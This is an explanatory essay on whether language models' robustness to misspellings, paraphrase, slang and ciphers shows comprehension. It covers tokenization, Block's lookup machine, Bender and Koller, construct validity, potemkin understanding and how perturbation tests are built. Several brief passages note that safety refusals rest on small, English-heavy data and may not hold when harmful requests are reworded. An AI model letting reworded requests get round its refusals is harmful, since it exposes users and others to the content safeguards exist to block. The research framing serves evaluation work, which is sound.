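# Robustness to Misspellings and Paraphrase as Evidence of Comprehension in Language Models

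## Surface form, tokens and what comprehension could mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Testers often change the spelling or wording of a question while keeping its meaning, then check whether the model's answer stays the same. It often does, which can make it seem that the model understands the question.

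Here is a question that most schoolchildren can answer, in five forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Which month comes before June? |
| Misspelled | Whcih month comes befroe June? |
| Paraphrased | June follows which month? |
| Slang | yo what month is right b4 june |
| Letter-shift cipher | Xijdi npoui dpnft cfgpsf Kvof? |

The answer is May every time, but the steps needed to reach it differ. For the clean form, a reader recognises the words, sees that "before" means one month earlier, recalls the order of the months and steps back from June. For the misspelled form, the reader must also correct the spelling. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that people do this with little effort and sometimes do not notice the errors. The paraphrase is spelled correctly but omits the word "before", so the reader has to work out that a month which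 June follows must come earlier. For the slang form, the reader must know that "b4" spells "before" by its sound. For the cipher, the reader must notice that every letter has moved one place along the alphabet and move all twenty-five letters back before starting on the question.

The *surface form* of a text is the letters, words and word order used to express its meaning. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a text, made to see whether the model's output changes. It is *meaning-preserving* if a competent reader would still give the same answer. *Robustness* is the degree to which a model's performance stays the same under a perturbation. A program that always printed "May" would be perfectly robust on the table above but useless, so robustness has to be considered together with *sensitivity*, the degree to which a model's answer changes when the meaning changes. For example, if "after"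 replaces "before", the answer has to become July.

### From letters to tokens

Most language models receive text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into *tokens*, usually words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. The model looks up a list of values for each number and computes with those values.

Many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into one unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

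Suppose, for illustration, that the list holds six merges: b+e, o+r, r+o, f+or, for+e, be+fore. The word "before" starts as six letters. The first merge turns it into be-f-o-r-e and the second into be-f-or-e. The third does not apply. The fourth gives be-for-e, the fifth be-fore, and the sixth the whole word as a single token. With the misspelling "befroe", the first merge gives be-f-r-o-e. The second does not apply, because the typo has reversed the "o" and the "r", but the third does and gives be-f-ro-e. No later merge applies, so the typo has replaced one familiar token with four fragments. Some of them may be common elsewhere ("be" is a word), but they are rare as parts of a word about time, and the sequence of all four is rarer still.

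A person can see that "befroe" and "before" contain the same letters, but the numbers that stand for the tokens don't show this. If a model treats the four fragments of "befroe" as it treats the whole word "before", something in its training linked them.

Real tokenizers break up correctly spelled words too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "bury", which splits into "b" and "ury", and reports that models generally do better on inputs in which no word breaks. The five forms of the June question therefore disturb the input to very different degrees. The paraphrase leaves the words whole and changes only which familiar tokens appear and where. "b4" is short and common online, so its tokens have probably appeared together many times in a model's training data. The cipher disturbs the input most, since "cfgpsf" stays as six separate letters under the six merges above.

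A small change can do harm even when it doesn't split a word into several tokens. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects models, changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Both words are single tokens, but 6 of 14 models got the changed question wrong.

### Where a model's abilities come from

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, with one task: predict the next token. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that this training tries to make as large as possible as

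L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Given "May comes before", the model scores better the more probability it puts on "June". The text needs no labels, so it can run to trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for the Olmo 3 models, whose makers published all the training data. Much text of this sort comes from the web, where misspellings are common, so a model sees many of them without anyone planning it. The coverage is uneven, however. Van Duijn and colleagues note that automatic filters for toxic text can also remove legitimate writing in African American English.

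After this stage, a model continues text, so it may well follow the June question with another quiz question. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good responses, and it learns to answer requests by imitating those responses. The instruction-tuning set for Olmo 3 Instruct contains 2,152,112 prompts on subjects including chat, mathematics, coding and science. Such training seems mostly to draw out abilities the model already has. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to adapt a trained model to mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes of added code and data, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance.

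Safety training teaches a model to decline or redirect harmful requests. The simplest method is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the instruction data. Many developers also train on preferences, using pairs of better and worse answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which training data with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct has a similar proportion, with 110,295 prompts across its three safety sets, or 5.1% of the instruction-tuning total. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, that is about 110 million tokens, or roughly one fifty-thousandth of the 5.9 trillion in the first stage of training. The neighbouring stages add more safety examples, but safety data remains a very small share of training.

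The data is also narrower, not just smaller. Existing safety datasets lean heavily towards English in both language and culture, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). Commercial developers seldom publish their full recipes, so Olmo 3 is used here as a proxy for models whose proportions may differ. Developers can also introduce values earlier in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the documents in the first stage, for models of up to 3 billion parameters. These models resisted attempts to get round their refusals better than ordinary models did, but adding the reflections only towards the end of the first stage worked at least as well on that measure.

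### Three senses of comprehension

Whether a model "understands" the June question depends on what "understands" means, and people who disagree often mean different things by it. Three meanings are worth distinguishing.

In the *functional* sense, a model comprehends a text if it gives the right answers across the situations where the meaning matters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes functional understanding similarly, as roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. For example, a model that understands "before June" should answer May in all five forms, and July when "after" replaces "before". If told that a museum is shut in the month before June, it should not plan a visit for May. Success in one kind of task can be misleading. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply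 it, in ways no person who could give the definition would. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) makes a related distinction between formal competence, the mastery of linguistic rules and patterns, and functional competence, the ability to do things in the world with language. It gives GPT-2, an early model, as an example of formal competence without much functional competence. It also concedes that the boundary is hard to place, especially for meaning.

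In the *representational* sense, a model comprehends a text if it has internal states that track what the text is about and its answers depend on those states. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and it recovered the full board. A powerful enough probe might work out the board itself, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model represents the board. The researchers got stronger evidence by editing the internal board, after which the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this as evidence that the model relies on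 its representation of the board rather than merely matching new moves to old sequences. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that such representation-based processing partly drives the behaviour of language models in general.

How much this settles is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models can develop internal states that track aspects of the world, but denies that this establishes understanding in the human sense. A match between internal states and outside facts does not yet show that the states *represent* those facts.

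The *grounded* sense also requires a connection between words and the things they refer to, through perception or action, or else a conscious grasp of the meaning. The classic argument is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagines someone alone in a room who cannot read Chinese but uses a rule book to choose which symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. The replies are fluent, but the person does not know what they mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the thought experiment to language models in 2020. In their version, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people talking over it. The octopus can manage small talk, but its imitation fails when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, because it has never had contact with anything the words refer to.

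Van Duijn and colleagues set out several replies. The meaning of many concepts, such as "justice" or "prime number", may lie largely in their relations to other concepts, and text is full of those relations. People also refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

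A perturbation test gives direct evidence about the functional sense, because the five forms of the June question are themselves situations in which the meaning ought to determine the answer. It can give a hint about the representational sense. If five such different inputs lead to one answer, they may pass through a common internal state, but finding out requires looking inside the model and, ideally, editing the state and checking whether the answer changes. The test gives almost no evidence about the grounded sense. If the rule book in Searle's room had enough entries for misspelled Chinese, the person inside could handle typos while understanding no more than before.

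### Pattern coverage, the rival explanation

Even in the functional sense, correct answers to altered questions have a competing explanation. *Pattern coverage* is success that comes from having seen many similar surface forms in training, without using the meaning. The web contains many sentences in which "month", "before", "June" and "May" appear close together, along with common misspellings of "before" and many uses of "b4". A model that had learned enough of these patterns could get from each familiar string to "May" without representing the order of the months.

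Pattern coverage is easy to confuse with two related problems. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It happens on a large scale. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test or validation sets inside datasets that they had planned to train on. A *shortcut* is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset, such as the word "June" when most of the questions that mention it have the answer May. Pattern coverage is harder to rule out than either problem because it requires only a great deal of varied text, not a leaked or badly built test.

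A model can predict well without an accurate representation of what it is predicting. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets. Tests on ordinary routes alone could not have distinguished this model from one with an accurate map.

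Another result from the same work complicates the contrast. An Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed the researchers' tests for a coherent picture of the board, while a model trained on games from human championships failed them. Random play reaches positions that good players never reach. This wider coverage apparently produced the coherent picture, so a large and varied training set does not by itself count against comprehension. The question is whether the model has learned only a collection of separate patterns from that variety, or something that also works on forms those patterns do not cover.

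Judging such a claim therefore raises two questions. The first is whether robustness to misspelling, paraphrase, slang and simple ciphers is evidence of comprehension, chiefly in the functional sense, or whether pattern coverage explains it just as well. The second is whether robust competence predicts robust safety. A model that answers the June question in all five forms learned to do so from trillions of tokens of varied text. It learned to decline harmful requests from a far smaller and more uniform set of examples, so its refusals may not generalize as widely.

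## What robustness can and cannot show about comprehension

The claim that a robust model understands what it reads rests on a short argument:

1. The model answers a question correctly, and still does so when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.
2. A model that comprehended the question would do this.
3. A model that relied on pattern coverage would not do it, or would do it much less often.
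4. So the model probably comprehends the question.

"Comprehends" has its functional sense here: giving right answers wherever the meaning matters. Each of the three premises can fail.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Write f(x) for the answer that a model gives to a text x, and let T be a meaning-preserving change, such as swapping two letters. The model is *invariant* under T if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

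Robustness is the degree to which this holds over many questions. Now let T′ be a change that alters the right answer, such as putting "after" in place of "before". The model is sensitive to T′ if

f(T′(x)) ≠ f(x)

Both conditions compare the model's answers with each other, and neither compares them with the truth. Three trivial programs for the June question show why this matters:

| Program | Same answer after a typo | New answer when "before" becomes "after" | Right on both questions |
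|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints "May" | Always | Never | Never |
| Prints a random month | 1 time in 12 | 11 times in 12 | 1 time in 144 |
| Prints the month after the right one | Always | Always | Never |

The program whose answers are a month late says June and then August, so it meets both conditions but is always wrong. To support the first premise, a tester therefore has to report accuracy on the original question, the reworded one and the one whose meaning was changed.

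### How far a passed test should move a belief

Suppose a model answers correctly and stays correct under rewording. How strongly this supports comprehension depends on how probable the result was under each explanation. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | comprehension) / P(result | pattern coverage)

Statisticians call the fraction the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio near 1 barely changes a belief. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values, and they assume even odds at the start.

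| Result | Probability under comprehension | Probability under pattern coverage | Likelihood ratio | Belief in comprehension afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Fails the easy test | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Passes a harder test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| Fails the harder test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 18% |

For the top row, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625. The easy test might use common typos, which a model relying on pattern coverage would usually handle too, so a pass adds only six points. The harder test might use a form that is rare in training text. Experiments that remove or change the meaning of a text, and one that uses a constructed language, are designed to produce ratios like the harder test's. Much of the disagreement about particular results is over the probability of passing under pattern coverage, which depends on training data that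 outsiders usually cannot inspect.

Repeating an easy test does not make up for its weakness, because the results are not independent. Whatever lets a model cope with "befroe" without understanding it will probably let it cope with "Whcih" as well. If ten typo tests were independent, passing all of them would multiply the odds that the model understands by 9/7 ten times, raising the probability above 92%.

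The example also leaves out a third explanation. A model could correct the spelling by a general rule and then answer from familiar patterns, and a typo test would not distinguish it from a model that understood the question. Swapping at most one pair of neighbouring letters in each word of "Which month comes before June?" gives 2,999 misspelled versions. Training text is unlikely to contain them all, so a model that handles every one has presumably learned something general, but that may only be how to spell.

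### Failing to read and failing to grasp

In the table, failing the easy test changes the belief much more than passing it does. This result depends on the assumption that a comprehending model fails only one time in ten, which may be far off for badly damaged text. Few people could answer the cipher form of the June question in their heads, but nobody would conclude that they don't know what comes before June. People sometimes fail on ordinary text too. The philosopher Ned Block remarks in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that people whose minds are working normally often misread sentences or get confused. If a heavy scramble makes half of all comprehending models fail, along with 70% of those that rely on pattern coverage, a failure lowers the belief only from 50% to 42%.

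Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the internal knowledge behind a capacity, from *performance*, the behaviour that exercises it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) sets out this distinction, drawing on the linguist Noam Chomsky and on Firestone. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone asks when a machine's odd failures reveal a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. A model may fail on a misspelled question because the tokenizer has broken a word into unfamiliar fragments, even though the model would understand the question if the word were intact.

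Without an independent check, this defence would excuse every failure. One check is to ask the model to rewrite the question with correct spelling. If it cannot, but answers the clean version correctly, it probably had trouble reading the original. If it restores the question perfectly and still answers "July", the misspellings are a poor explanation for the error. Critics can err in the opposite direction by holding models to a standard that people do not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence.

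Language models sometimes fail on changes that make the text no harder to read. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. Such a failure is stronger evidence against comprehension than a failure on scrambled letters. A model that comprehends text need not be robust to every change, but it should be robust to those that leave the text easy to read.

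### Whether behaviour alone could ever settle it

The remaining premise is that a model without comprehension would fail. Block's paper contains the best-known argument that no amount of good behaviour can guarantee comprehension. Block imagines a machine built to hold an hour's typed conversation. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers lists every string in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and stores the list in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one and prints its next sentence. At each later turn, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends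 partly on the processing that produces it.

A machine that looked up its replies in a stored list would be perfectly robust if the list included misspelled and reworded sentences. It would also be sensitive to changes in meaning, since the programmers would have stored a different reply to "after June".

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and arrives at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a conversation of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the target is a definition of intelligence and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. That reply has much less force against a claim about evidence. A tester wants to know what probably produced an actual model's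 answers, and a model with limited storage could not hold the complete list. Later in the paper, Block describes a more worrying machine, a hybrid that stores relatively few conversations and uses a bag of tricks for everything else. Since people converse imperfectly, such a machine might do as well as most of them. A language model that relied on pattern coverage would be more like this hybrid than like the full list.

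Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose octopus appeared earlier, start from training instead of storage. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

between expressions e and the communicative intents i that people use them to convey. To understand is to recover i from e. The five forms of the June question are five expressions with one intent, so understanding them would produce invariance. A system trained only to predict strings, however, sees the expressions and never the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that no quantity of expressions supplies what is missing. They compare it with training a model on all the well-formed Java code on a public site, without any inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program.

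In "Climbing towards NLU", Bender and Koller consider the reply that a huge amount of text might be enough. They answer that people keep forming new intents, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of prompts and responses. They grant that such an approach could still earn high scores on tests that do not demand perfection. Their position therefore predicts that the usual robustness tests will mislead. It is also hard to refute with any behavioural result. For example, they write that if translation systems trained without paired texts matched the best supervised ones, one could conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. In Bayesian terms, their prior odds that such a system understands are so close to zero that no likelihood ratio a test is likely to produce would change their conclusion.

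Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained purely on string prediction, a concession their critics can use. They allow that a dataset labelling how two texts relate in meaning goes beyond form, and that the tests programmers attach to code, which pair inputs with outputs, would give a learner partial grounding. Instruction tuning and preference training add at least indirect evidence of what people mean by their requests. A chatbot that has gone through both stages is therefore no longer in the position of Bender and Koller's octopus, which learns only from the messages it overhears on an undersea cable.

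*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave the sceptical view its slogan. It describes a language model as a stochastic parrot that stitches together sequences of forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender's later commentary, *Stochastic Parrots*, describes the phrase as one of several attempts to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text. The 2021 paper also argues that people make sense of fluent text so readily that they credit the machine with meaning they supplied themselves. A perturbation test with a fixed answer key removes that error, because an answer such as "May" is right or wrong however generous the reader is. The stitching claim is also easier to test than the argument about intents. If a model copes with forms that have few counterparts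 in its training data, or if editing its internal representation of a game board changes its moves as the edited board requires, then the stitching must at least involve something more abstract than stored sequences.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) survey both sides of the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They argue that human understanding rests on concepts, which are compact mental models of causes that let someone predict, explain and reason about what would have happened otherwise. They compare the growth of understanding to astronomy's move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses. A language model may reach the same answers through an enormous set of correlations. Early language models used shortcuts. For example, BERT scored close to people on a test of reasoning about arguments, but fell to random guessing when researchers changed the test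 so that words such as "not" no longer helped predict the answer. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that at larger scales any test may contain correlations too subtle for people to notice.

They ask whether correlations on such a scale would still count as shortcuts if they did everything that human understanding does, and they suggest that models may have a "mode of understanding" of their own. This is a reasonable answer to those who treat human cognition as the only possible standard. But the label could fit any successful system, including Block's machine, until someone specifies which tasks a system with each mode should be able to do and which it should fail.

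Others accept that behaviour is all there is to the matter. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas has written that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". The most exact version comes from Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*. They define understanding relative to a domain, which consists of questions q, a probability for each question and a score S between 0 and 1 for each answer. A system understands the domain if

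average S ≥ PG and P(S = 0) ≤ RID

One definition of understanding requires a passing grade, for example 0.7, and limits how often the model may give "ridiculous" answers, which score 0, for example to a rate of 0.001. It tolerates a few ridiculous answers because people also have occasional lapses. If a question belongs to the domain, so do its natural rephrasings. On this view, robustness to paraphrase is part of understanding rather than evidence of something behind it, and looking inside the model adds nothing.

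Block's machine is the standard objection to defining understanding by behaviour, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham would accept that a system understands if its behaviour fits understanding in every respect. Their definition covers every question in the domain, though, and a tester asks only some of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is ridiculous, a tester must ask about 3,000 randomly drawn questions and get no ridiculous answers. A few hundred reworded quiz questions are far too few, even if behaviour is all that matters. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations, which should reduce the number of questions needed because an explanation implies answers to many similar questions. This works only if a system that explains a concept correctly also applies it correctly.

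### Construct validity

Whichever position a tester takes, they need to know what a robustness score measures. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and developed the idea of *construct validity*. A *construct* is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or comprehension, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is said to measure. According to Lin, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores and not to the test itself, so evidence that a test works for people does not automatically apply to a model.

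Lin calls consistency across equivalent wordings *parallel-forms reliability*. Reliability matters because a score that changes with the punctuation can hardly measure comprehension, but it is separate from validity. Bathroom scales that always show 60 kilograms are reliable but useless, like the program that always prints "May", because their output does not depend on the input.

The further evidence needed to show comprehension depends on the account of validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three. On Borsboom's causal account, the quality must exist in the system and cause the scores, which for comprehension comes close to the representational sense. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the particular conclusions people draw from the scores. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct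 by its place in a network of expected relations, so a measure of comprehension should rise and fall with the other abilities that comprehension supports. Freiesleben prefers this "nomological" account for language models, partly because researchers can easily give one model many different tests. The account also suits the functional sense well. A model that stays correct under misspelling should also detect when the meaning changes and use the information in new tasks. If it doesn't, the robustness score probably measures something narrower than comprehension.

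Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for language models, are often published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined the quality they claimed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include varied phrasings, which human exams rarely need.

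### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why tests made for people might fail on models, and try to measure how often they do. An examiner can judge a student from a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

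Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept. An *interpretation* is a function f that marks each text in X as a valid or an invalid use of the concept, and f* is the correct one. Let F_h be the interpretations that people might hold and F_l those that language models might hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that answers them all correctly must be f*. A person who passes the keystone therefore understands the concept, but a model may pass it and still misjudge other texts in X. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and each text that such a model gets wrong is a *potemkin*. Keystone tests are valid for models if F_l = F_h, or more generally if models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

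The intuition about robustness rests on the same reasoning. Children do not misunderstand "before" in ways that the five forms of the June question would miss, so a child who answers all five correctly surely understands the word. Nobody has shown that the five forms would also catch a model's misunderstandings.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured potemkins in two ways. One was a benchmark of 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, with each concept's definition as its keystone. Seven models defined the concepts and then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of questions about using a concept that a model got wrong after defining that concept correctly.

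The other procedure needs no hand-made benchmark. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and produces a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then grades these answers in separate queries. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, because the procedure misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. As a preliminary step, they measured *incoherence* by asking models whether examples the models had just generated were examples of the concept.

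| Measure | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model | Average before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) | about 28% wrong |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude-3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) | 40% wrong |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude-3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) | 40% wrong |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | 0.03 (GPT-o3-mini) | 0.64 (GPT-4o) | 11% inconsistent |
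| Automated lower bound | 0.62 | 0.36 (Claude-3.5) | 0.86 (Gemini-2.0) | 31% inconsistent |

The last column matters because guessing gets 50% right on yes-or-no tasks, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those tasks to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 on classification therefore means the models got roughly 72% of the answers right, so they do fail, but less often than the score suggests.

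The failure rates are also uneven. When asked to generate examples in game theory, Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time, while Claude-3.5 had a rate of 0.22. Claude-3.5 made no errors in generating or editing examples of psychological biases. Each model generated only one example per concept, so these figures rest on about ten answers each. The two automated measures also don't fit together as one would expect on a nomological account. Claude-3.5 was among the most incoherent models but had the lowest potemkin rate, and the two scores correlate at about −0.5 across the nine models. Nine models are too few to put much weight on the exact figure, but it gives little reason to think that both scores measure the same underlying defect. Some of the disagreements in the automated procedure may also be performance errors, such as a mistake in a long calculation.

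The largest gap is that no group of people took the same tests, although the argument depends on how people misunderstand concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they believe no person who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, such as GPT-4o explaining a rhyme scheme correctly and then failing to follow it. For other tasks the assumption is doubtful. Plenty of students can define a psychological bias and miss it in a long post from an online forum, and the benchmark needed a majority vote among three psychologists to label such posts. When the researchers made the keystone stricter by also requiring several correct classifications, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. That supports their view, but it is hard to say how unusual the pattern is without a human comparison.

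The rates come from models from 2024 and early 2025 and are weak evidence about later ones, but the point about testing does not depend on them. These models explained concepts far better than they applied them, which is direct evidence against the proposal to accept explanations in place of many separate questions. Robustness tests can miss this gap because they change the wording and usually keep the task the same. A model could define a haiku correctly however the question was misspelled, paraphrased or enciphered, and still be unable to write one.

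## Making altered texts that keep their meaning, and measuring the loss

A tester carries out a robustness test in five steps:

1. Choose the kind of change and its severity.
2. Generate the altered texts.
3. Check that each one still has the same right answer.
4. Run the clean and altered versions of the same items under the same conditions.
5. Compare the results item by item.

### Generating the texts

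| Kind | How to make it | What can go wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | A program replaces, adds, drops or swaps letters | Dropping a letter turns "month" into "moth" | A dictionary lookup that rejects real words, and a list of protected numbers and symbols |
| Paraphrase | Translate the text into another language and back, or have a model rewrite it | "Which months come before June?" has five answers | An automatic comparison of meaning, then human readers |
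| Slang | A speaker rewrites the text, or a program swaps in words from a list | The result mixes expressions that no real group of speakers would combine | Speakers of that variety read the text and answer the question |
| Translation | A translator or a translation program converts the text | German "Billion" means a thousand times an English billion | A bilingual reader compares the versions |
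| Cipher | A program applies one rule to every letter | The rule has no entry for "z", or skips capitals | A program decodes the text and compares it with the original |

Severity means something different for each kind of alteration. For typos it is the number of errors per hundred words, while a cipher becomes much harder if the tester doesn't tell the model the rule. Testing several levels is best, because very light and very heavy changes both give weak evidence.

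Typos can be random or keyboard-based. A random typo might turn "before" into "befqre", while a keyboard-based one is more likely to give "befpre", because "p" is next to "o". *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing. It puts typos in longer words more often, leaves numbers unchanged, and swaps neighbouring letters only if different hands type them, as in "befroe". On average, people judged 10 of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's typos natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 with random typos.

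The choice between keyboard-based and random typos can greatly change the result. On a mathematics test with seven typos for every ten words, a small Gemma model scored 38.8% with MulTypo's keyboard-based errors and 12.0% with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data included realistic typos. If so, keyboard-based typos are a better test of how a model will handle users' errors, but good performance on random typos is stronger evidence against pattern coverage.

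One way to paraphrase a text is back-translation, which means translating it into another language and back. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals, used languages unlike English, such as Japanese and Finnish. It accepted a paraphrase if its character-level similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that range the text has hardly changed, and below it the meaning may have drifted.

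The other common method is to have a language model rewrite the text. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini and then filtered the results. They measured word overlap by dividing the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text, and rejected any rewrite that scored 0.8 or above. "June follows which month?" shares three of its four words with "Which month comes before June?", so the pair scores 0.75 and passes. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for the same information. Finally, a separate model checked that each text implied the other, since a rewrite that adds or drops a condition should fail in one direction.

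Model-written paraphrases may understate the loss. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that these paraphrases did little harm to most tested models' performance, and pointed out that rewriting may make a question easier by standardising its language. Models can also refuse to paraphrase a question, as one did for 31 of 53,966 questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), mostly because of explicit content. So few refusals hardly matter for a general test, but refusals could badly distort a test built from harmful requests.

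### Checking that the meaning survived

Whether a change preserves the meaning depends on the task. Replacing "physician" with "doctor" is harmless in most questions, but not in one that asks how many letters the word has.

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, and words split or run together. It found only five failures, such as a damaged "greater than" in a question about quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

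However, raters can easily agree closely when nearly every text is good. In a separate check of paraphrases, about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so a rater who gave high marks without reading would have agreed with the others almost every time. Romanou and colleagues therefore planted bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to see whether the raters noticed.

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people reviewed 1,072 pairs of wordings that an automatic check had passed as having the same meaning, and agreed with the check on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. If 3% of rewordings ask something different from the original, a model may lose up to three points by answering them correctly as written. A measured loss of two or three points would then be poor evidence of fragility.

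Some mistakes affect every item. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied models that grade other models' output. They had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, much as "Is this statement correct?" and "Is this statement wrong?" call for opposite replies. Consistent graders therefore appeared inconsistent. A tester can catch this mistake by listing what each possible answer means under each wording.

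### Giving every model the same text

The tester should generate the altered texts once and give the same ones to every model. If each model rewrites its own questions, its score depends on how it rewrites as well as how well it answers, and a model whose paraphrases stay close to the original wording gets an easier test.

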